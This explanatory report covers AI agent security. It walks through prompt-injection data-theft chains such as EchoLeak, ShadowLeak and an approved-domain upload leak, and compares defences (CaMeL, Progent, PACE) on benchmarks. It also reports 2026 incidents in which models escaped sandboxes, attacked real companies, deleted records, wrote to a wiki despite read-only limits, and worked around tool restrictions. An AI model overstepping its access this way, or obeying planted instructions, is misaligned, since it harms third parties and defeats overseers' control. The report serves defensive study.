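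The logged-in staff session is harder to deal with, because the website may not offer a login with fewer rights.

Browsers also have programming flaws, and they routinely process hostile pages. But a few large companies maintain the main browsers and update them constantly, while Hou and colleagues put the number of MCP servers at nearly 60,000. A well-maintained browser may be safer software than a tool server picked from a catalogue, even though a browser session gives the agent more power. A browser agent that accepts WebMCP tools loses part of that advantage, because any site it visits can supply tool descriptions that nobody has reviewed.

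### Which attacks remain with in-house tools

If the shop writes all its tools and gives the model a fixed list, outsiders cannot flood the catalogue, and suppliers cannot poison a description or change a tool after review. Jawad and Brunel leave vetted company catalogues out of their claims for this reason. They add that an attacker could still compromise a trusted publisher. For the shop, that would mean compromising one of its developers' accounts. Requiring a second person to approve every change makes such an attack harder.

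Ordinary software faults remain even when everyone who builds and runs the servers is honest. Hou and colleagues made that assumption and still confirmed 118 faults. Tokens with excessive rights are just as possible on servers built in-house.

Even the shop's two short refund functions probably depend on outside libraries to connect to the database and the payment service. A malicious update to the payment library could send money without going through the shop's checks, so the shop also has to pin its library versions and review their updates.

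## How permitted calls combine to leak data, and rules that prevent it

Suppose the shop has reviewed every tool, pinned its library versions and given each tool its own short-lived token, so each tool works exactly as described. A stranger may still be able to get a customer's home address from the assistant, because reviewing each tool separately doesn't cover what the model can do by passing one tool's result to another.

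### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data through a language model agent that has three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content (text or images an attacker could have created), and sending information out. He advises people who combine tools never to give one agent all three, because no known method reliably stops a model from following planted instructions.

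The condition indicates whether theft is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. An agent with all three properties may run for a long time without a leak, because the newest models resist most planted instructions. Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95 percent of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in web security.

The three properties often come from different tools, which different people may have approved. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from many sources. Data can leave through almost anything, including a tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click. A single server can also supply all three properties. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders could read.

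A logged-in browser has all three properties from the start. The session gives access to private data, any page may contain a stranger's text, and the model can send data out by putting it in a URL it opens. With separate tools, the developer can leave out one of the three properties.

### The confused deputy

In such an attack, the agent has permission for everything it does. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority for their own purposes. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the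 folder, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

The refund assistant is in the same position as the compiler whenever it acts on a stranger's text. The database checks whether the assistant has permission to read an order, which it does.

### Three harmless tools and a leak

So far, the assistant has served customers logged in to a chat, and the shop's code lets `look_up_order` return only their own orders. Suppose the shop also connects the assistant to its support inbox. `read_email()` returns the next unanswered email, and `send_reply(email_id, text)` answers it. Many customers write from an address that isn't in their account, so the developers remove the ownership check, and `look_up_order` now returns any order.

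Each tool looks harmless on its own. `read_email` can't change or send anything, `look_up_order` only reads the shop's database, and `send_reply` can write only to the person who wrote in.

Three permitted calls can leak a customer's name and home address. A stranger sends an email whose text gets the model to look up another customer's order. The model reads the email, looks up the order, and sends a reply containing that customer's name and address. Restricting replies to the sender doesn't help, because the stranger is the sender. All three calls follow their schemas, and an auditor would notice the leak only by comparing the order's owner with the reply's recipient.

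Removing any one of the three properties breaks the chain:

| What the shop removes | How it could do so | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Staff read the emails and enter only the order number | Much of the work the assistant was meant to save |
| Private data | `look_up_order` returns only orders from the sender's own account | Automatic answers to unknown addresses |
| The way out | The model picks from eight prepared replies, which can carry 3 bits | Replies that fit the case |

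The restriction on private data probably interferes least with this shop's work. The code, not the model, has to match the email's sender to an account. It should also send the reply to the address stored in that account, since people can forge a sender's address.

The trifecta describes only data theft. If the shop removed `send_reply`, an email could still steer the model into calling `issue_refund`, and the shop would have to rely on its refund limits to contain the loss.

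### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and it was made public on 11 June.

The attack started with one email to an employee, who didn't have to open it or click on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email along with other company material, the email's text led the model to put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the data out.

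According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its check that removes links. Microsoft also allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The paper treats EchoLeak as a combination of parts, none of which would have leaked anything alone. The data left through the software that displayed the answer, which was not a tool, so a complete list of Copilot's tools would not have revealed this path.

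The same paper describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user has connected it to Gmail and the web. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the inbox and then visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's browser nor their company's computer monitoring would necessarily have recorded it.

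### An approved domain and a stranger's account

Claude can run code in an isolated environment. In 2025, Anthropic let that environment contact a short list of domains by default, mainly for downloading software packages. The list also included Anthropic's developer API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how this allowed a leak in October 2025.

The victim asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted instructions. Claude follows them: it collects data the victim can access, such as an earlier conversation, saves it as a file and uploads it to Anthropic's file storage. The planted text includes the attacker's access key, so the file goes into the attacker's Anthropic account. One upload could hold 30 megabytes, or 240 million bits, compared with 1,200 bits for a web address.

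Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, reported this to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. Rehberger argued instead that the default network setting was a security flaw. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. The attack required network access, which was on by default in certain plans (SecurityWeek, *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*). The weakness came up again in January 2026, when *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company Prompt Armor had used the same approved domain to take files from Cowork, another Anthropic product.

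The allowlist worked as written, since every request went to an approved domain. But an allowlist only restricts which domains requests can reach, regardless of who owns the account there. This is a problem for any service where strangers can open accounts, including file storage, code hosting and shared documents. EchoLeak instead exploited an approved service that forwarded requests elsewhere.

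Rehberger proposes letting the environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A developer could do this with a gateway that adds the user's key to each request and rejects requests with any other key. The gateway would have to read the contents of encrypted requests, which takes more work than checking a domain name.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

A developer who needs all three properties in one agent can put rules in the software around the model, where they still apply after an attacker has steered the model. CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind that Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, then tracks where each value came from.

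Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer the latest email from customer 301 about a missing parcel. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the tool definitions, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an order number, looks up the order and sends its delivery status to customer 301.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The planning model never receives the email's text.
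3. To extract the order number, the program calls another model that has no tools. This model reads the email and returns a value in the requested form.
4. The software attaches a label to each value, recording its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels of the arguments with the shop's rules. One rule might say that details of an order may go only to the customer who placed it.

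Planted text in the email can't add a call, because the program already exists. It could still make the reading model return order 58102, which belongs to customer 309. The program would then look up that order and try to send its details to customer 301. The software would block the reply, because the label on those details names a different customer. The fixed plan protects only the choice of actions, so the system also uses labels to protect the values passed between them.

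The labels also address the confused deputy problem. The software now checks both whether the assistant may send replies and whether the information in a given reply may go to its recipient.

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around it, and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that it lowers task success. Many useful requests also can't be planned in advance. If the employee writes "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planning model can't determine which tools the program needs.

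### Progent: rules on each call

Progent, which Shi and colleagues developed, leaves the agent's design alone and checks each call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the shop, one rule might allow `send_reply` only for the email that the employee mentioned. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the model receives an explanation and can try something else.

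Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and can revise it as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, which turn out to involve reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's chat account. The original policy doesn't cover the tools for these tasks, so the model has to expand it. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following that instruction would also require expanding the policy.

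To control this, Progent compares the old policy with the new one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, the software applies it automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve the change. The permissions can therefore never grow without approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model that drafts the policy. In the tests, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

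Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. They report that task success stayed about the same. The initial policy alone lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent, and careful human review lowered it to zero. The extra model calls add time and expense, but the paper gives no figures for either.

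The main results don't test the guarantee about growing permissions. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every change automatically, so an attacker who fooled the drafting model would have gained the permission. The 1.0 percent therefore depends on how often that model was fooled. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the rules.

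### PACE: checking effects and origins

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks each call just before it runs, without fixing a plan in advance. It freezes the call so that its arguments can't change, works out from the tool's schema what effects the call would have, and then makes two separate checks.

The path check searches for a connection from untrusted text or protected data to a potentially harmful effect. The effect check tests whether the user's original request authorised each effect, including its target and any budget. Text the model writes or reads can't add to these permissions. If the assistant tried to send customer 309's address to a stranger, the path check could trace the address to a protected record, and the effect check could find that nobody had authorised sending it there.

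The path check is too strict by itself because, in an agent that reads emails, most later calls depend on something a stranger wrote. On AgentDyn, a benchmark for defences in changing environments, the check flagged a path to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, using it alone reduced task success from 76.8 to 13.6 percent. The effect check alone left task success at 64.6 percent and stopped every attack in the sample.

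PACE therefore has two versions. The strict version enforces both checks, and the paper's proofs apply to it. All the experiments used the other version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and can repair some calls without rechecking them. This version has weaker guarantees, so the measured results don't describe the strict one.

An automated attacker that revised its text up to 50 times was tested on 30 AgentDojo attacks that aimed at something the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 21 cases without PACE and in none with it. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11 percent. Li and colleagues recorded processing time and token use but published no summary of either. Someone has to describe each tool's effects before PACE can check them.

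### The three systems compared

Li and colleagues also ran CaMeL and Progent on the same benchmarks, using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives the range across the three models. The attack success rates are for the group of attacks that succeeded most often against each model.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
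|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48–100% | 63–76% | 20–33% | 63–75% |
| CaMeL | 0.3–36% | 35–60% | 0–6% | 0–4% |
| Progent | 3–69% | 58–64% | 6–12% | 10–27% |
| PACE | 0–8% | 60–75% | 0–0.1% | 61–74% |

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance and can't adjust it to what the agent finds. This is its main weakness and could explain its collapse on AgentDyn, but so could a poor adaptation of CaMeL to the benchmark.

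The PACE paper's comparison warrants caution, partly because it includes the paper's own defence. It also reports that nearly all AgentDojo attacks succeeded against two undefended models from 2026, whereas Shi and colleagues measured a 6.8 percent attack success rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Elsewhere in the paper, five of CaMeL's six results with Qwen on one benchmark are identical to those of another defence on a different benchmark, which looks like a copying error. PACE did worse on a smaller AgentDyn sample with Qwen, halving task success from 66.7 to 33.3 percent.

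The results support the more limited conclusion that rules outside the model can stop most attacks in these benchmarks, and that the resulting drop in completed tasks depends heavily on whether the agent has to change its plan as it goes.

### What the rules miss

Progent or PACE would enforce even a wrong policy, such as the shop's first refund rule, which allowed two refunds for the same order. A vague request can also lead to a wrong policy, because the drafting model has to guess which permissions the request implies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which people easily get wrong when they write them by hand.

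An attacker can also stay within the permitted values. If a user asks an agent to book any hotel in a city, planted text may steer it to the attacker's hotel without breaking a rule. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could simply change them. The problem extends beyond hotels. Li and colleagues compared AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with what the users had asked for and found that 375 required something the request hadn't authorised. The other 254 passed that check, including 84 of the 144 banking cases. PACE's other checks may stop some of them, but the test with 30 attacks used none of these cases.

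Some leaks also bypass the calls that a policy governs. Progent doesn't check the text of the model's answers, which is where EchoLeak hid its data. PACE treats the final answer as a possible leak, but it recognises protected data only as a copy or in a standard encoding, so a paraphrase can get through. In the approved-domain leak, the model ran a program, and a rule about `run_code` could have checked only the program's text. A gateway that checks the account would be more useful there.

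### Rules for clicks

All these systems rely on information about what a call does. A `send_reply` call specifies an email and contains the reply text, so a rule can compare the recipient with the owner of the data. A rule can't check a click this way, because the click's effect depends on the page. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't handle agents that click in a browser or on a desktop. They suggest that a future version might restrict clicks to a region of the screen, such as one application's window. This could keep an agent out of other programs, but it wouldn't limit what a button inside the window does.

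On the WASP benchmark for web agents, PACE lowered the highest attack success rate from 19 to 7 percent with Qwen, from 10 percent to zero with DeepSeek and from 5 percent to zero with OpenAI's model. Surprisingly for a security measure, it also raised task success by 8 to 14 percentage points. In a smaller test, the component that adapts and repairs calls raised task success without either security check, so part of the gain may come from fixing clumsy actions. In the same comparison on WASP, agents using FIDES, which labels data by origin much as CaMeL does, completed between 0 and 60 percent of the tasks, compared with 79 to 87 percent without a defence.

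Rules are also easier to write for WASP than for the open web. Li and colleagues could describe the benchmark's actions before the final tests, and PACE refuses any operation that nobody has described. On an unfamiliar site, the developer would have to describe the actions before the agent arrives, or use a general description of a click that doesn't reveal what the click does.

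## When models exceed the access they were given

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). No outsider had planted an instruction on the page.

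Defences against prompt injection don't help here, because there is no hostile text to find. Narrower access might help, and the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 allow a rough test. In some, the model had live web access by design, while in others somebody had left a connection open by mistake or the model got past a limit.

### Forms and other actions on live sites

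Southern reports that the model wrote in the police tip that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms, so the model broke no rule by sending the tip. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

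In another evaluation, Anthropic did tell Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. An instruction to stop before the last step works only if the model can identify the final click, which it may not be able to do on an unfamiliar page.

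These cases come from the review that Anthropic published on 9 October. The review also covers a model that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a university's server after the university's public analysis tool had returned an error. Other models worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. In one of the fee cases, Claude Mythos 5 was working for an Anthropic researcher and not in a test. Anthropic calls most of this conduct "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

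The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models live internet access in cybersecurity tests to see what they would do. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and deceptive emails. The researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviors, so the number of runs is the better measure. About one run in 12 included such an action, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first scan of its own tests. The models and tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to live access alone.

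A cached web would have prevented all of these actions, because the model would never have contacted the real sites. It would also have prevented legitimate use of the university's analysis tool, which runs on the university's own computers. To let a model practise with forms, a developer can build a working copy of the site, as in WebArena, but the model must not be able to reach the original when the copy breaks.

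### Connections left open by mistake

Four Anthropic models attacked real organisations during exercises that should have been offline. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

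Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The developers had chosen to allow no access, but they had no check that the connection was closed.

Irregular, the security firm that built these exercises, also found a case in which OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access and broke into a real website. According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, Meta reported a similar incident during an evaluation that Irregular was conducting. Because Irregular was involved each time, these cases are poor evidence of how often such mistakes happen elsewhere. A source told Axios that the internet connection was meant to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, each side had its own understanding of what access the model had, and they did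 not compare these before the test.

### Limits that a persistent model got past

In July, several OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that OpenAI later confirmed its models had also taken information from US government websites during training and evaluation, and had disrupted an Australian one.

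On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The search tool returned nothing useful. The model found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including "What is the capital of France".

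That model was already working on a cached web. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found a way outside the "offline world" the company had built for training. The isolation around the model had a gap. A cached web controls only which pages a model receives through its tools, so separate isolation is needed to keep it from reaching anything else.

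A read-only restriction has also failed. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, outside researchers describe about 18,000 posts on public websites, mostly on a little-used German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers' best guess is that the agents had a timed research task and permission to read the web but not to write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Critics of WebGPT's read-only browser had warned that a model could change things by reading, and this is a large-scale example. The researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's configuration.

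Models can get around even the limits on a single tool. Several Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, did this with a length limit in some of Anthropic's fetch tools. The limit is meant to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, so the models weakened a defence against outsiders while only trying to finish a task.

OpenAI writes that its previous models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, whereas a newer one often kept trying. Its developers had told this model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a block on external access to do so. Those instructions overrode the developers' own in the same way that planted text does, although nobody had written them as an attack.

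The table sorts the cases by the access the developers meant to give. The last column is a judgement about what would have been enough to prevent the harm.

| Case | Intended access | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip and other unwanted forms | Live browsing | A cached web, or code that blocks submissions |
| UK institute's 10 runs | Live internet | A closed connection |
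| Anthropic's four break-ins | None | A check that the connection was closed |
| OpenAI's July incident | Closed test environment | Stronger isolation |
| OpenAI's September incident | Cached web | Stronger isolation |
| Posts on the public wiki | Reading only | A cached web with working isolation |
| Limit in Anthropic's fetch tools | Live fetching with a length limit | A cached web with working isolation |

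Choosing narrower access would have helped where the developers had allowed more than the task needed. In the break-ins and both OpenAI incidents, they had already chosen narrow access but failed to enforce it.

### What the test conditions explain

Most of the models behind the serious incidents were running without their usual safeguards. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had left them off in July because it expected the models to stay in the closed environment. Anthropic and the UK institute had turned off the classifiers that block hacking to measure what the models could do. The models also had orders to attack something. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would attack a company.

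Anthropic's prompts also stated that the model had no internet access, which made it easier for the model to mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends writing these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. It also recommends confirming that a task can be solved, because a model with an unreachable target tends to look for another way to finish.

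The false statement only partly explains the models' behaviour. Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued when the changes made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, which Anthropic at first presented as an encouraging sign, but it continued in most of the reruns.

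In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better on the real internet.

In September, Anthropic judged such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases are some evidence against that judgment. They were far milder, but the police tip came from a task unrelated to hacking, and a filter for cyberattacks isn't designed to stop such an action. Nearly all the known cases still come from testing or training, but that is where the companies searched, so the lack of cases from customers is weak evidence that there are none.

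### Fast alerts and slow stops

A developer who wants to keep a connection open can watch it and intervene. OpenAI's September incident shows how long that can take.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a target OpenAI set in August. Its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that on 20 September the monitoring flagged the model's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By the August rule, the run should have stopped within about 48 minutes (15 + 3 + 30).

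An automatic stop should have ended the run but didn't work, and Diario TI reports that someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection was well within the target time, so faster alerts would have saved OpenAI a few minutes at most, while a working automatic stop would have saved more than two hours.

Whether such a delay matters depends on how many steps the harm takes. OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through the newer monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left their environment. The models broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving, so even a slow manual stop would have been in time. Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. But submitting a form takes one click,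 so even an alert within 15 minutes would have come too late to prevent it. To prevent harm that takes a single call, the software has to check the call before running it, as the shop's code does with refunds.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend an alert that automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts so nobody can alter them later.

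### Moving models off the live web

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company is also removing or repairing training environments that reward a model for working around a tool's restrictions. When Anthropic tested its tools for blocking unsafe actions, they stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew about those cases. The UK institute is building network controls that restrict when its agents can reach the internet.

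OpenAI paused frontier training after the September incident and restarted it on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that research is riskier than customer use because models in development may not have finished their safety training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models keep their browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but that these connect only to stored web content. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

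The training systems still have some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, which OpenAI kept because staff need to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI then had teams of agents, built on its strongest hacking models, look for weaknesses. According to Business Standard, the agents got some access to the internet through flaws in nearly all of the connected services. They also broke out of the virtual machines that isolate tasks from one another, and found a way to communicate between tasks.

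In the statement that ETV Bharat quotes, OpenAI adds that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The agents had received source code and configuration details, so a model in training might find less than they did. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions, though outside evaluators warn that they have not verified all the fixes. If another weakness remains, OpenAI is relying on its monitors to detect a model that exploits it and on the automatic stop, which failed on 20 September.

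### The case against full disconnection

OpenAI could also cut the remaining connections by air-gapping its data centres, or physically separating them from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

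Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter standards, though only partial measures, caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it covers. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had complained in September that people outside the company underestimate how hard it is to isolate a model, but called the problem tractable.

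OpenAI responds to the drawbacks of an air gap by cutting off the models' internet access while keeping the data centres connected. Researchers can still work remotely, and the models still learn to search and browse. This doesn't remove all the risk that an air gap is meant to address, because a model could also escape through any connection the staff use.

Adler's objection to separating whole data centres applies much less to narrowing each connection that remains. A metrics service mainly needs to send out numbers in a fixed format, and an authentication service needs to confirm who is asking. OpenAI could limit both as the shop limits its refund tool. But the weaknesses its agents found are software faults, which a narrow format doesn't always prevent, so OpenAI would have to keep testing each service.

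OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but Engadget notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still lists sandboxed environments for models in research among several layers of protection. But OpenAI builds many of its recent models to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf, so after release these models work on the live sites that OpenAI kept them away from in training.

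## Whether rules should follow the model or its access

OpenAI trains its newest models on stored web pages and then releases them to work on live sites. An approval that covered only the model would treat the two settings alike. The case for governing access has three premises:

- The harm a system can do depends on what its model is capable of and on what the system can reach.
- What it can reach may change overnight, without a new model.
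- An approval tied to the model alone therefore goes out of date.

### Capability and reach

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues based their 2023 proposal for auditing AI, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, on the first premise. They use "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities a system's surroundings give it to affect the world.

They also distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if given any access. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the access it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do by using its present access to get more. In their example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers can still get the sum if it can browse to a calculator.

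If the shop adds a shell to its refund assistant, the model's absolute capabilities stay the same, since it could always write programs, but its contextual capabilities now include running them. If the machine also holds the payment password, the model's reachable capabilities include paying refunds past the shop's limits.

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that auditing should increase with either capability or affordances, and that any proposed change in affordances, including new tools, weaker guardrails and wider release, should go through an audit. They treat the line between training and deployment as an imperfect proxy for access, because a model can have dangerous access while still in training. The incidents of 2026 support this point. Nearly all the known cases came from testing or training, so an approval required only at release would not have covered the access involved.

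Access also changes easily. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted about 4,888 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, and a developer can connect many of them in minutes. An agent that runs code doesn't need ready-made tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that writes its own function for sending emails, bypassing the email tool its organisation controls.

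The third premise counts against both kinds of rule. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a model's provider can change it on a schedule the customer doesn't control, so a system validated yesterday may today run on different weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An approval tied to access alone would also go out of date. The argument therefore supports approving a model together with its access, and reviewing the pair when either changes.

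Changing the model affects risk less when code outside the model enforces the limits. The shop can lose at most 500 euros a day with any model, because ordinary code enforces that maximum. A browser agent's safety depends far more on the model. Without added safeguards, text containing planted instructions steered Claude Opus 4.8 in far more browsing scenarios than it did Opus 5. The shop could therefore change models after a light check, whereas the browser agent would need new attack tests.

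### Proposals for governing access

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position for a practical reason. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level they become dangerous. Policymakers don't have to wait for agreed thresholds, because they can already restrict a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, all of which lie outside the model. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site (an affordance) but lack permission to post there. The playbook calls for a new assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Both it and the 2023 framework come from Apollo Research, and Stix worked on both, so they are not independent support.

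The deployment context consists of a system's use and its setting. An AI system that transliterates old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable framework from ExxonMobil, which gives an agent two ratings on five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating limits how high the permission rating can be. Reviewers then lower the permission rating until they find the risk acceptable, and they reject or redesign the system if even the lowest level is too risky. ExxonMobil used the framework to give a capable data-engineering agent a lower permission rating than its capability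 would have allowed.

This framework allows more capable models more autonomy, while the Apollo framework requires more auditing of them. Both can be right, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes at its assigned task but can also do more with whatever it can access.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a paper from the AI law research institute LawAI, proposes that approval cover a specific deployment as described in the request. The US Congress would ban certain government uses of AI by default. To get an exception, the president would submit a description of the system, its guardrails, its authorised users and uses, and the modifications permitted.

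Structured access has a similar name but concerns what users can do with a model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers control this, preferably by keeping the model on their own servers. The proposal leaves open what the model can do to the outside world, though both questions arise when a customer builds an application. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-3 suggested that the company would probably accept a chatbot limited to mathematics but wanted to avoid open-ended ones. Because OpenAI's servers received every prompt, the company could in theory notice if an application became broader than its developer had promised. A provider today could watch for new tool definitions in the same way, although it would see only the declared schema, not the tool's code.

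### Hilton's objection

Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, argued in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm, so only heavy restriction would bring a meaningful benefit. Heavy restriction would also hamper research, which he found hard to justify. He added that research with some access exposes problems while the stakes are still low.

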